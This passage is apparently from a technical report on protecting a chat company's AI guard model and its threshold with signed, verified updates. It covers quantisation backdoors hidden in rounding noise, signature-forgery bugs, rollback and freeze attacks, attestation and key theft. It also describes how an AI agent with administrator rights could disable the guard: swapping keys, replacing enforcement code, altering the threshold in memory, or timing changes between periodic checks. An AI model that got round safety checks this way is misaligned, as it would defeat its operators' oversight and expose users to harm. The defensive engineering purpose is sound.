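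Their estimates for ordinary processors do not quite agree. They also say that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. At that speed, hashing the chat company's 16-gigabyte guard would take 6 to 12 seconds. All 1,000 servers can hash their own copies at the same time, so the time required is no reason to skip the check when installing an update. GPU hashing would be more useful if the company wanted to check the guard every time it loaded the model, or had many large models to check.

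### How quantisation breaks the link to the signed model

Even a perfect check doesn't protect the company if the supplier signed a different version of the model from the one the servers run. This often happens because of quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to about 4 would shrink the guard from 16 gigabytes to roughly 5. Quantisation also changes nearly all the stored data, so the supplier's signature no longer matches.

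A third party often quantises the model and can sign the smaller file, but a dishonest one could add a backdoor before signing. To check the file against the supplier's original, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the bytes.

In their October 2026 paper, Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no usable model file. None of the other 198 came with all the information needed to repeat the quantisation exactly.

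The result of 0 out of 198 overstates the problem. No file could have passed the part of the test on how the quantising program was built, because GGUF has no field for recording that. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the collections.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the collections. Using only the information their publisher gave, they could reproduce one. After they added two missing details, they reproduced seven on a standard PC processor and five on an ARM processor. The missing details were:

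- The recipe, which sets how many bits to use for each part of the model. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests one standard recipe, but the publisher had often used another.
- A compiler setting that controls how the program rounds numbers.

Rounding matters because a processor can calculate a × b + c by rounding after each step or only at the end. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.03. If it rounds after each step, the product 1.44 becomes 1.4, and the sum 1.43 also becomes 1.4. If it rounds only at the end, the sum is 1.47, which becomes 1.5. The quantising program uses such sums to choose a scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the stored numbers. In one 4-bit model, the compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights.

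Some quantisers also use a calibration file, which records how important each weight is. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and model, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. Using their version changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data). The quantiser therefore has to publish the exact calibration file, not just explain how to make it.

### Hiding an attack among rounding differences

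If two honest quantisations can differ, a mismatch does not prove that somebody tampered with the model. A verifier could accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai calculated that an attacker could alter about 2 million of the 1.1 billion 4-bit weights in one model and still pass a test that allowed for honest variation.

Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent a single word. None of their three statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three questions they tried. They did not test a guard model, but one that answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe" might be open to the same attack.

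Their remedy is to make the quantisation exactly repeatable:

1. The quantiser signs a manifest with the hashes of the original weights and the calibration file, the recipe, the build details, and the tokenizer and other supporting files.
2. The quantising program uses a compiler setting that gives the same rounding on different machines. In the one model they measured, this had no detectable effect on quality.
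3. Independent people repeat the quantisation and publish whether their result matches.

Checking a random sample would not be enough. If an attacker has changed 10 blocks out of a million, someone who checks 1,000 blocks has only about a 1% chance of finding one.

The remedy has so far worked on only a few models, all from one publisher, and one file still would not match. It also cannot detect a supplier who prepares the original model to become harmful when quantised honestly. The company therefore has to test the quantised guard itself. Quantisation can also move scores slightly, so a request that scored 0.71 might score 0.69 afterwards and get past the threshold.

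The chat company can avoid most of the problem by quantising the guard before the final signatures. It first verifies the supplier's signature on the original, then quantises the model on two separate machines and compares the hashes. If they match, it tests the smaller model and lists that file in the manifest. The supplier or the outside evaluator can repeat the process before adding a signature, so everyone signs the file that will run.

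### What the UK code of practice requires

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers several of these steps, but it is voluntary and does not ask for signatures. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

- Developers shall publish hashes of the model components they give to others.
- Developers and operators shall have ways to track, authenticate and control versions of their AI assets.
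- Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings that affect how the system works.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new model and test it again.

A published hash helps only if users get it from a source the attacker cannot change. Someone who breaks into a download site can replace both the model and the hash next to it, but cannot forge a signature without the private key. The code is also weaker on settings than on models. A company could publish the hash of its guard and log every change to the threshold, but still let one employee raise the threshold to 1.7 without approval.

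## Checking the signature on the deployed system

Even careful signing doesn't protect a server whose checking code accepts bad signatures. Programmers often get this code wrong. GCVE's *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature* lists 1,476 vulnerabilities of this kind, the latest from August 2026.

### Six steps in order

When an update arrives, each of the chat company's servers should do the following:

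1. Parse the envelope strictly. This is the outer layer, with the type of update, the signers' names and their signatures. Reject it if anything is missing, repeated or left over.
2. Look up each signer's public key in the server's own list.
3. Confirm that these signers may approve this type of update, and that there are enough of them.
4. Verify the signatures on the exact bytes of the manifest and its type label.
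5. Hash every file and compare the results with the manifest.
6. Install all the files together or none of them.

If any step fails, the server keeps the version it already has.

Loose parsing in step 1 can let an attacker forge a signature without the private key. To verify an RSA signature s, a server computes s^e mod n, where n and e form the public key, and reads the hash from the result. Suppose e is 3, n has seven digits and the file's hash is 47. An attacker can submit 78 as the signature. Its cube, 474,552, is smaller than n, so taking the remainder doesn't change it. A server that reads the 47 and ignores the other four digits accepts the forgery. NIST therefore requires the server to confirm that nothing follows the hash, and requires e to be larger than 2^16.

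In steps 2 and 3, the server must not take its keys or rules from the update it is checking. The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, requires every device to have its trusted root keys from the start. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, lists a flaw in a deployment tool that read its settings from the downloaded package. An attacker who could publish a package could include the setting "verify: false", and the tool might then install the package unchecked. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar problem in Supermicro's server-management firmware, where an attacker could direct the checker to a fake table in an unsigned part of the update.

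The server also needs to require a sensible minimum number of signatures. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026), one version of The Update Framework's software allowed a minimum of 0, so an update with no signatures would pass the check. An attacker needed a compromised or badly configured download site to exploit this.

The server reads the type label in step 3, before verifying it. This is safe because the signature covers the label, so step 4 fails if somebody changed it. After step 4, the server can read the rest of the manifest and compare the manifest's target and purpose with its own. Cosign, a signing tool, had a faulty type check and could report "Verified OK" for a signed statement of the wrong type, according to OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026).

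Programs sometimes carry out step 4 without using the result. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44900* (2026) describes a program for German health records that ran the ECDSA check but never tested the result, so it accepted any signature in the right format.

Checking files against a list of hashes (step 5) has little value without checking the list's signature (step 4), since an attacker who can change a file can also change an unsigned list. Vulners, a database of security flaws, lists this mistake in the updater for GoSign Desktop. It also matters that the server checks a new guard model before opening it, because a malicious file could exploit a bug in the program that loads models. The Update Framework does not release a file to other programs until the checks are complete. Its signed list also includes file sizes, so a device can stop a download that exceeds the listed size.

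Step 6 prevents a power cut from leaving a mixture of versions, such as the new guard model with the old threshold. Keyfactor's *Implement Secure Firmware updates for CRA* recommends keeping two storage areas, A and B. While the device runs from A, it writes the update to B and checks it there. It then restarts from B and returns to A if B doesn't work.

### The blank signature that Java accepted

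From version 15, released in 2020, Java accepted an all-zero ECDSA signature for any file and any public key. Madden, who discovered the flaw in November 2021, traces it in *CVE-2022-21449* to a rewrite of the elliptic-curve code that left out two checks.

A server should first reject any r or s outside the range from 1 to q − 1. Java skipped this check, so an attacker could submit r = 0 and s = 0. The next step is to compute w = s⁻¹ mod q. Zero has no inverse, because nothing multiplied by 0 gives 1. But Java computed inverses as s^(q−2) mod q, which is correct for every other number and gives 0 when s is 0. The rest of the calculation was then:

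- w = 0
- u1 = Hw = 0 and u2 = rw = 0
- [u1]G + [u2]K = [0]G + [0]K, which is the extra point that acts as zero
- That point has no X coordinate, but Java's code produced 0 for it.
- Since r is also 0, the two matched and Java accepted the signature.

Java multiplied the hash H and the public key K by zero, so neither affected the result. The second missing check would also have caught the forgery, because NIST requires the server to reject any signature that leads to the zero point. The range check also needs its upper limit, since q is equivalent to 0 modulo q.

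The same omission breaks ordinary DSA, with a slightly different signature. If s = 0 and the program computes inverses in the same way, then u1 = u2 = 0 and

v = (g⁰ · y⁰ mod p) mod q = 1.

The signature (1, 0) therefore passes the check for every file. Madden reports that Oracle, which maintains Java, fixed a similar bug in its DSA code at the same time.

If the chat company's updater had used the faulty version, an attacker could have sent a threshold of 1.7 with three blank signatures, each under a different key holder's name. All 1,000 servers would have counted these as three approvals. The HSMs and the 3-of-5 rule would not have stopped the attack, because it required no keys.

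Oracle released the fix in April 2022, more than five months after Madden's report. OpenJDK (2022) rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Madden's employer, ForgeRock, gave it 10 because so many login systems relied on these signatures.

### A checker that failed open

A checker fails open if an error makes it accept an update. This happened in OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. Its package manager, which downloads and installs software, uses a signed list of packages and their SHA-256 hashes. OpenWrt's *Security Advisory 2020-01-31-1* (2020) explains that the program mishandled the space before each hash. It stopped reading too early, got a hash of zero length, and skipped the comparison.

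An attacker who controlled the network could pass on the genuine signed list and substitute a malicious package of the same size. The router correctly verified the list's signature. The package manager ran with full administrator rights, so the attacker's code could take over the router.

OpenWrt corrected the handling of the space, but a different bug could have produced another empty hash. In the patch *Harden checksum verification in error cases*, Jonglez (2020) proposed that the program stop if it found no hash on the list or could not compute one from the file. The patch still let users override the check with a command-line option. The chat company should leave out any such option, because an attacker or an AI agent able to start the updater could also use it.

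A safer program starts with the answer "reject" and changes it to "accept" only after all six steps have succeeded. A crash, a missing file or an unexpected value leaves the answer at "reject".

### At installation, at each load and while running

A server may run the same guard for months, so an attacker has plenty of time to change it after installation. Checking again later catches some of these changes:

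| When the server checks | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | A bad update | Edits to the installed files |
| At each load | Edits since installation | Changes in memory, and files swapped after the check |
| While running | Changes in memory that last until the next check | Brief changes, and changes to the checker itself |

The company should check the guard both at installation and at each load, since hashing the model again takes only seconds.

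A check at load can still miss tampering if the server reads the file twice. Suppose the server hashes the threshold file, confirms the hash, and then reopens the file to read the threshold. An attacker who can write to the disk can replace 0.7 with 1.7 between the two reads. The attacker has more time with the guard model, because they can alter the start of the file while the server is still hashing the end.

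The remedy is to copy the file once into memory that other programs can't change, then hash and use that copy. If the model is too large to hold in memory twice, the safety team can sign the top of a tree of hashes. The server then checks each block against the tree while loading it.

Checks on the running guard are harder to rely on. If the server compares the threshold in memory with the signed value every ten minutes, an attacker can change the threshold just after one check and restore it nine minutes later, before the next. The company can also test the guard by sending requests that it should always block. This would reveal that the guard had been disabled, though not how, but an attacker who recognised the test requests could make the guard block only those.

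### Secure boot

An attacker who can replace the checking code doesn't need to get a bad update past it. Secure boot protects that code by having each stage of the start-up process check the next one before running it. On one of the company's servers, the full chain would be:

1. Code in read-only memory uses the root public key to check the boot loader.
2. The boot loader checks the core of the operating system.
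3. The operating system checks the updater and the enforcement code.
4. The enforcement code checks the manifest, the guard model, the rule file and the threshold.

The protection ends at the first stage that doesn't check the next one. Secure Boot on an ordinary PC mainly covers the software that starts before Windows or Linux, so the company has to set up the later links itself. If it leaves out link 3, for example, someone could replace the enforcement code with a version that ignores the guard's score, and the server would still start normally.

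A machine may also need more than one chain. TechTarget gives the example of a hard disk controller that has its own processor and firmware. The firmware in an AI server's graphics processors, network card and management controller also needs to be checked, because altered firmware in one of them might interfere with software that the main processor has checked.

If a stage fails its check, the machine halts its startup. It can then replace the faulty software with a known good copy from protected storage, as Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) likewise requires recovery as well as the prevention and detection of unauthorised changes. For the chat company, a server that can't load a valid guard should not answer users until somebody repairs it.

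### Remote attestation

Secure boot happens inside the machine, so an outside evaluator can't see whether it worked. Remote attestation lets the evaluator confirm what the server loaded. It depends on a security chip that keeps a running record, R. Before each stage of the start-up process runs the next, it hashes that stage and sends the hash to the chip, which computes

new R = hash(old R ‖ hash of the next stage).

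The chip resets R to its starting value only when the machine restarts. A malicious boot loader can add false entries for later stages, but it can't remove its own entry, because the previous stage recorded the boot loader's hash before running it.

The evaluator then goes through three steps:

1. Send the server a fresh random number.
2. Receive the random number and R, both signed with a private key that the chip never releases.
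3. Verify the signature using the chip maker's certificate, and compare R with the value computed from the approved files.

The random number prevents the server from sending an old report. The method covers the guard only if the last stage also records the hashes of the guard's files. Like a check at load, it can't detect somebody changing the threshold in memory afterwards. It also fails if an attacker extracts the chip's private key, which timing attacks on security chips from Intel and STMicroelectronics showed is possible.

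A dishonest company could let the evaluator inspect one properly configured server while using other servers to answer the public. To prevent this, the signed report can include the public key the server uses for its encrypted connections. Users can then confirm that they are connected to a server with an approved guard.

Trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the rest of its machine, can produce similar reports. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on using these environments to create a credible record of how a model was trained.

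### Who can replace the checker

A signature check binds only people and programs that cannot replace the checker. How much protection it gives depends on who controls the machine.

Users of a hosted model can only send requests, so they cannot modify the checker. If the company restricts administrator rights, most of its engineers can't either. But the company itself can replace anything on its own servers. If it promises a regulator that nobody will weaken the guard without an outside evaluator's signature, the regulator has to trust the company or ask for attestation.

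An appliance is harder to protect because the customer keeps it in their own building. Suppose the company sells a hospital a sealed machine containing the chat model and its guard. Secure boot stops the hospital's staff from installing altered software by ordinary means, but a determined owner can open the machine and replace parts. Physical faults, such as a brief change in voltage, can also make an unprotected chip accept an invalid signature. If the company required attestation before sending each update, it would detect many software changes but not every physical change.

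The hospital has the opposite concern, that somebody altered the machine before it arrived. A NIST practice guide shows how buyers can compare a computer's parts with information that its maker stored in the device. The hospital may also want to approve each update, so that the company can't weaken the guard on its own.

An AI agent with administrator rights on its own host can defeat the check without forging a signature. It could add its own public key to the server's list, replace the enforcement code, or change the threshold in memory. Secure boot would detect altered enforcement code at the next restart, but the agent could do a lot of damage before then and might be able to postpone the restart. The obvious remedy is to take away the agent's administrator rights, though a flaw in the operating system could let it regain them.

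People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers with whatever software they like. If the developer supplies a signed guard with the model, a user can delete the line of code that calls the guard and run the model without it. The signature still lets people who want the guard check that nobody has altered their copy, but it doesn't restrict anyone else. A chip with a built-in guarantee processor could prevent the model from running without the guard, but only on machines that contain such a chip.

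### Moving the checker to separate hardware

The company can protect the guard from an agent by running it on a separate computer that acts as a gateway, as Governable AI does with its rule enforcement module. The model's server sends every reply to the gateway, which checks the signatures on its own guard files, scores the reply, and passes it on or blocks it. An agent with full control of the model's server can reach the gateway only by sending it replies to check.

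For this to work, the gateway must be the only route out. If the model's server also has an ordinary internet connection, the agent can use that instead. The two computers must not share administrator passwords, or an agent that finds a shared password can take over both. The gateway should run as little software as possible, because any bug in the code that reads replies could give the agent a way in.

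The main drawbacks are that the gateway needs its own graphics processor to run the guard model and adds a short delay to every reply. One gateway could serve several model servers, but if it failed, all of them would have to stop answering.

Separate hardware doesn't constrain the company itself, since its administrators also control the gateway. An outside evaluator could hold the gateway's administrator passwords, but the company would still have physical access. FlexHEG's tamper-proof enclosure is meant for this situation. Petrie and Aarne consider a guarantee processor built into the AI chip more secure than one added later, because signals that never leave the chip are harder for an attacker to alter. A processor added beside a finished chip would be quicker to deploy but might be easier to disconnect.

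### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can test the checker without reading its code. They should use a spare server running the same software as the production servers, and keys that the company has set up for testing. The first test is to send a genuine update and confirm that the server installs it. Without this test, a broken checker that rejects everything would pass all the others.

The server should reject each of the following updates and keep its old files:

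| What the reviewer sends | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| A threshold file changed to 1.7, with the original manifest | The server doesn't compare hashes |
| The same file with a manifest changed to match, and the original signatures | The server doesn't verify the signatures, or ignores the result |
| An update signed with a key that isn't on the server's list | The server takes keys from the update |
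| An update with an empty signature or none at all | The checker fails open |
| An ECDSA signature with r = s = 0 or r = s = q, or a DSA signature of (1, 0) | The range check is missing |
| A production threshold signed with the research group's key | The server doesn't check what each key may sign |
| A list of rejected guard models signed with the safety team's key | The server doesn't check the purpose |
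| One valid signature submitted three times | The server counts signatures instead of signers |
| A correctly signed manifest with one hash missing | The server skips the comparison |
| A genuine update with an extra settings file | The server accepts files that nobody signed |

The company should also run a standard set of tests on the cryptographic library. Google's free test suite, Project Wycheproof, would have caught the Java flaw, according to *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* (Böck, 2022). Madden ran the suite after discovering the bug, and it found the problem immediately. The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the updater or the library, since a rewrite can introduce new mistakes.

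The reviewer can then cut the power halfway through an installation and check that the server restarts with either all the old files or all the new ones. To test for a swapped file, they can pause the guard program after it checks the threshold but before it uses it, change the file on the disk, and see which value the guard applies.

Finally, the reviewer should log in with the same rights as the company's AI agent and try to replace a public key, stop the enforcement code and change the threshold in memory. If any of these attempts works, the agent can switch off the guard even if the server rejected every update in the table.

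## Blocking old, withheld and mismatched updates

A guard model that the safety team signed two years ago still passes signature verification today, even if the team has since found a serious flaw in it. An attacker who can't forge a signature can still deliver any file the team has ever signed.

Suppose release 7 of the chat company's guard misses dangerous requests that users write backwards, and release 8 fixes this. An attacker who controls the network between the download site and the servers could try three attacks:

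- **Rollback:** The attacker sends release 7 to a server that already runs release 8. The signatures are genuine, so the server reinstalls the hole.
- **Freeze:** The attacker withholds release 8 from a server that still runs release 7. The server asks for updates, gets the same answer as yesterday and assumes that nothing is new.
- **Mix-and-match:** The attacker combines files from both releases, such as the new guard model with the old threshold. If the new model gives lower scores, most dangerous requests then get through.

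A single manifest for all the files prevents the last attack. But the company may want separate manifests, because two members of the safety team can approve a lower threshold, while a new guard model also needs approval from the supplier and the evaluator. If the company uses separate manifests, it needs another way to show which ones belong together.

### A fake company becomes an official mirror

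Many Linux distributions rely on mirrors, which are servers that hold copies of the distribution's software and are run by outside organisations. A mirror doesn't have the signing key and only passes on files that the distribution has signed.

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, tested how easily an attacker could run a mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a website and a fictitious administrator, and rented a server for $200 a month. They asked CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu to list it as a mirror. All five agreed, and military and government computers were among those that downloaded software from the server.

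The researchers served only genuine, current files. They used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate what an attacker could have done with 25 outdated package versions that had exploitable flaws. If a package manager had let the attacker mix versions from different dates, about 900 computers would have installed one of the flawed versions. If it had forced the attacker to offer a complete collection from a single date, fewer than 500 would have done so. A package manager that also blocked rollback and freeze attacks would have protected all of them.

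These estimates are rough. Most package managers refuse to downgrade a program that is already installed, and the researchers couldn't tell new installations from upgrades, so they may have overcounted victims. But they picked the flawed versions at random, while a real attacker would look for flaws in popular packages. The experiment gives stronger evidence that it was easy to become a mirror. None of the ten package managers they studied could stop a freeze attack.

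A message on a Debian mailing list (2010) objected that a "proactive" user could detect a malicious mirror by checking public lists of security flaws. That may work for an expert with one computer, but 1,000 servers that update automatically have to detect the attack themselves. An encrypted connection stops someone on the network from swapping files, but it doesn't stop the mirror itself from doing so.

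### The four roles of The Update Framework

Cappos and Samuel then worked with developers of the anonymity network Tor on The Update Framework (TUF). TUF builds on Tor's updater, Thandy, which Mathewson (2009) described as immune to rollback and able to detect mirrors that withhold updates. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) divide signing among four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs its own kind of file.

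The expiry periods in this table are ones the chat company might choose:

| Role | What its file contains | When the role signs | Expires after | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many must sign | When a key changes, and before expiry | 1 year | Updates signed with the attacker's own keys |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file in an update | For each release, and before expiry | 3 months | Altered files |
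| Snapshot | The version number and hash of every targets file | When a targets file changes, and before expiry | 2 weeks | Mix-and-match |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the newest snapshot | Every hour, automatically | 1 day | Freeze |

Each of these files also has its own version number. To prevent rollback, a server stores the last number it accepted for each file and rejects anything lower.

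A targets file is a manifest. The main one can delegate by naming other people who may sign manifests for particular files. The company could therefore have a model manifest, which lists the guard model, and a settings manifest, which lists the threshold and rule files. The snapshot shows which versions of the two manifests belong together.

Suppose a server has model manifest 7 and settings manifest 12. The company publishes a new guard model with matching settings. The server then does the following:

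1. It asks whether a newer root file exists. If not, it checks that its present one hasn't expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date. The file says that the newest snapshot is number 21, and the server has number 20.
3. It downloads snapshot 21 and checks its hash against the timestamp file, then its signature and expiry date. It also confirms that no manifest has disappeared or gone back to a lower number. The snapshot lists model manifest 8 and settings manifest 13.
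4. It downloads both manifests and checks them against the snapshot, along with their signatures and expiry dates.
5. It downloads the guard model, threshold file and rule file, and compares their sizes and hashes with the manifests.
6. It passes the files to the company's installer, which installs them together.

If an attacker substitutes settings manifest 12, it fails in step 4 because the snapshot requires number 13. An old snapshot fails in step 3, and an old timestamp file fails in step 2.

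The attacker can still keep resending the server its current timestamp file, but only until that file expires, at most 24 hours after the company signed it. The server can then detect a problem, but it can't distinguish an attack from a broken cable. Because the company signs a new timestamp every hour, it has about 23 hours to repair a broken signing machine before any server detects a problem.

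Under The Update Framework's specification, a server stops without an error if the timestamp file has the same version number as before. This step comes before the expiry check, so a program that follows the steps literally could miss a freeze. The server should check the expiry date of its stored timestamp even when it receives an identical copy.

### What each stolen key allows

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with each role's keys, assuming that the attacker also controls what the servers download. With the chat company's expiry periods, the results are:

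| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Freeze a server for up to 2 weeks, until the snapshot expires |
| Snapshot | Nothing on its own |
| Targets | Nothing on its own |
| Snapshot and targets | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp and targets | Freeze a server for up to 2 weeks |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Mix manifests, and freeze a server for up to 3 months |
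| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any file |
| Root | Appoint new keys for every role, then install any file |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because a networked machine uses it every hour, but it is also one of the least useful to a thief. Samuel and colleagues consider one key enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role. They recommend requiring several signatures for the root and targets roles, and even a small project can require two. The company can keep the root and targets keys offline.

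The current specification makes the hashes in the snapshot optional, but the company should include them. Without them, a thief who had stolen the targets key could forge a model manifest, number it 8 and send it to servers that expect number 8.

The other shortcut is to sign snapshots automatically. A thief who had the targets keys and broke into the release system could then upload a malicious manifest, and the company's machines would sign the snapshot and timestamp for it. If a person has to approve each snapshot, the thief also has to deceive that person. If snapshots expire after two weeks, someone has to approve at least 26 a year.

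### Uptane and other users of the framework

Uptane adapts TUF for cars, which contain many small computers that control parts such as the brakes and the engine. The manufacturer runs two repositories of signed files. The image repository lists all approved software, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for which software each car should install. A computer in the car installs an update only if the information from both repositories matches, so an attacker who breaks into the director repository can't add new software.

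Some of these computers are too slow to run all the checks. Uptane lets them check only the director's targets file, but according to its guidance, an attacker with the director's key could then make them install malicious software.

TUF is widely used. Docker adopted it in 2015 for signing packaged applications, according to The Update Framework's *Timeline*. VMware's *TUF Enhancing Software Update Security* (2020) lists Amazon's Bottlerocket and Google's Fuchsia as operating systems that use it. Sigstore, the service that signs AI models with short-lived keys, uses TUF to distribute its own root keys, as The Update Framework's *News* reports. Among newer projects, Morphir's *Tool release metadata* specifies TUF for its software releases and requires at least two root signatures.

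Adding TUF to an existing system can take years. Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues proposed it for PyPI, the main collection of Python software, in *PEP 458* (2013). More than ten years later, EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) reported that the plan still wasn't in use. The chat company has an easier job because it controls both the signing machines and the servers, and protects only a few files, rather than many thousands of packages from different developers.

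### Version counters and undoing a bad release

A server can reject old versions only if it has a record of the newest one it has accepted. If the company restores a server from last month's backup, that record will be a month old. A newly built server has no record at all. *Mercury* (2017) describes the same weakness in package managers, which can easily reject an old version of a program the user has installed, but not of one the user has never installed.

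A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that can only go up. Some chips store it in tiny fuses and permanently burn one for each increase, so 64 fuses allow 64 increases. An attacker can't lower the counter by restoring a backup or gaining administrator rights.

But the company can't lower the counter either. Suppose release 9 turns out to miss attacks that release 8 caught. If the counter is already at 9, the server rejects release 8, although the company now wants it back.

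One way to undo a faulty release 9 is to publish the files from release 8 again as release 10. This works because the version number is in the manifest, not in the guard model itself. But the company has to collect all the signatures again, possibly at night, while the faulty guard keeps running. Signing release 10 in advance would be quicker, but anyone who obtained it could use it to undo release 9.

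The company could instead keep a separate security number in the hardware and raise it only when a release fixes a flaw that attackers could exploit. If releases 8 and 9 both have security number 5, the hardware accepts either. Uptane recommends this approach for car software. It also warns that if the number is never raised, an attacker who took over the director could reinstall any old version.

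Neither method helps if release 9 fixes a serious flaw but introduces another. The company then has to decide which flaw is worse, or restrict the service until it has a repaired version.

The server should raise its counter only after the new release has started and passed a few tests. If it raises the counter first and the new release crashes, the server can't go back to the old copy in its other storage area.

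A counter also gives attackers a way to block updates. In a fast-forward attack, somebody with stolen keys signs a file with a huge version number, such as 1,000,000. Every genuine update then looks like a rollback. If the stolen keys were timestamp or snapshot keys, TUF can recover, because the server deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces those keys. A hardware counter can't be reset this way, so the server should refuse to raise it by more than a few steps at once.

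### Expiry dates need a trustworthy clock

If an attacker sets a server's clock back by a month, an expired timestamp file can look valid, and the freeze can continue. Setting the clock forward by a year makes every file look expired, so the server rejects genuine updates.

Under Uptane's guidance, car computers should reject any time earlier than the last one they accepted. This prevents an attacker from turning the clock back, but the attacker could still freeze it. The guidance also advises against taking the time from GPS satellites, whose civilian signals are easy to fake, and recommends sources that prove who sent the time.

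Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, used software to search a mathematical model of Uptane for attacks. They found six new weaknesses and five known ones, and the group that maintains the standard confirmed them. In one attack, the attacker blocks the messages that tell a car's computers the time. The standard was unclear about whether a computer should then abandon the update. If the computer continued with the last time it had received, an old file never expired, and the attacker could keep the software at an old version indefinitely.

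The researchers studied the written standard, so a particular manufacturer's cars may not have this flaw. Any company that uses expiry dates still has to decide what to do when the time is missing. The safest rule is to treat a missing time as a failed update check.

A server with a network connection can also check for updates without knowing the date. As in remote attestation, it sends a fresh random number, and the timestamp service signs that number together with the newest snapshot's version. The server then needs only a timer to measure the time since the last reply. If it restarts, it must get a new reply before it answers users.

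For the chat company, hourly checks by 1,000 servers would require 24,000 signatures a day, or about one every four seconds. This method is less suitable for a car because it may spend days without a connection.

### What to do when the safety software expires

TUF leaves this decision to its users. FlexHEG's proposed chips would lock themselves after about three months without new rules, but a shorter limit or another kind of machine may need a different response.

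An expired guard still blocks everything it blocked before it expired, and it may have no security holes. Expiry means only that the server can no longer confirm that it has the newest version, so running an expired guard is much safer than running without one.

| Response | For a chat service | For a car on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody can exploit an old hole, and users can usually wait | Reasonable only once the car has parked |
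| Run restricted | Most users keep a service while the riskiest features are off | Can limit the danger, if the change is gradual |
| Carry on | Attackers can't shut down the service by blocking updates | Avoids the immediate danger of a sudden stop |

If the chat company stopped every server as soon as its timestamp expired, an attacker could shut down the whole service by blocking updates for a day. A broken signing machine would have the same effect, and that probably happens more often than a successful attack. But if the servers kept running indefinitely, an attacker who knew about a security hole could keep it open for as long as they could block updates.

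The company could combine the three responses:

- After one day without a valid timestamp, the server alerts the staff and continues as normal.
- After three days, it lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and switches off risky features, such as running code.
- After two weeks, it stops answering users.

The safety team has to sign the restricted settings in advance and store them on every server, because a server that can't get updates can't download the settings either. Under this schedule, an attacker might use an old security hole for three days before any restrictions begin, so when the company publishes an urgent fix, it should disconnect any server that hasn't confirmed the new version within an hour.

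A car needs a different schedule. Suppose a signed rule limits how sharply its AI can steer at each speed, as in the Governable AI design, and the rule expires during a journey. Stopping in fast traffic could kill someone, while the expired rule is probably still adequate. Even suddenly limiting the car's speed could cause a crash.

The car should therefore check the expiry date before it sets off, and start only if the rules will remain valid for longer than any likely journey. If a long delay causes them to expire on the way, it should finish the journey and warn the driver. After that, it could allow a few short trips at low speed so that the owner can reach a garage. Without a limit on these trips, an owner could avoid stricter rules by keeping the car offline.

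Some machines cannot safely stop while in use. A hospital ventilator, for example, should keep running its old software and alert the staff, who can move the patient to another ventilator before updating the first one.

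## Harmful updates that carry a valid signature

A server can carry out every check correctly and still install a harmful update, because somebody signed it with the right key. In most of the well-known attacks on signed software, the attackers stole a key or changed the software before its owner signed it, without breaking the mathematics behind the signature. The failure most relevant to AI safety software did not involve an attacker.

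### Stolen and misused keys

Stuxnet was a program built to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran. It installed drivers with valid signatures from two hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec dates the first signed driver to 25 January 2010. The certification authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, almost six months later. The next day, researchers found a new driver signed with JMicron's certificate. ESET (2010) confirmed that JMicron had used the same certificate on its own drivers. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

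Stuxnet did not spread through anyone's update service, and only its drivers were signed. Windows accepted the drivers because it trusted any company with a suitable certificate. The chat company's servers would have rejected them, since they accept only files signed with keys on their own list.

In 2018, attackers used ASUS's official update service to deliver a backdoor. They altered an ASUS program from 2015 and signed it with two of the company's real certificates. Kaspersky found the malicious code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users, but the total number of affected users is unknown. The code checked whether the address of the computer's network card was on a list of targets and downloaded more malware only if it was, so it did almost nothing on most machines. Kaspersky recovered over 600 target addresses.

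Kaspersky does not know how the attackers signed the files. It suspects that they either copied the certificates and their keys or used a machine on ASUS's network that held them. ASUS signed other files with a certificate that has stricter hardware requirements, and the attackers never used it. This suggests that a hardware security module (HSM) would have made the attack harder.

ASUS had also signed at least 3,000 genuine files with the two stolen certificates, so it could not easily revoke them. A month after Kaspersky's report, the company was still signing new software with one of them. A safety team can make revocation easier by using a separate key for each type of file.

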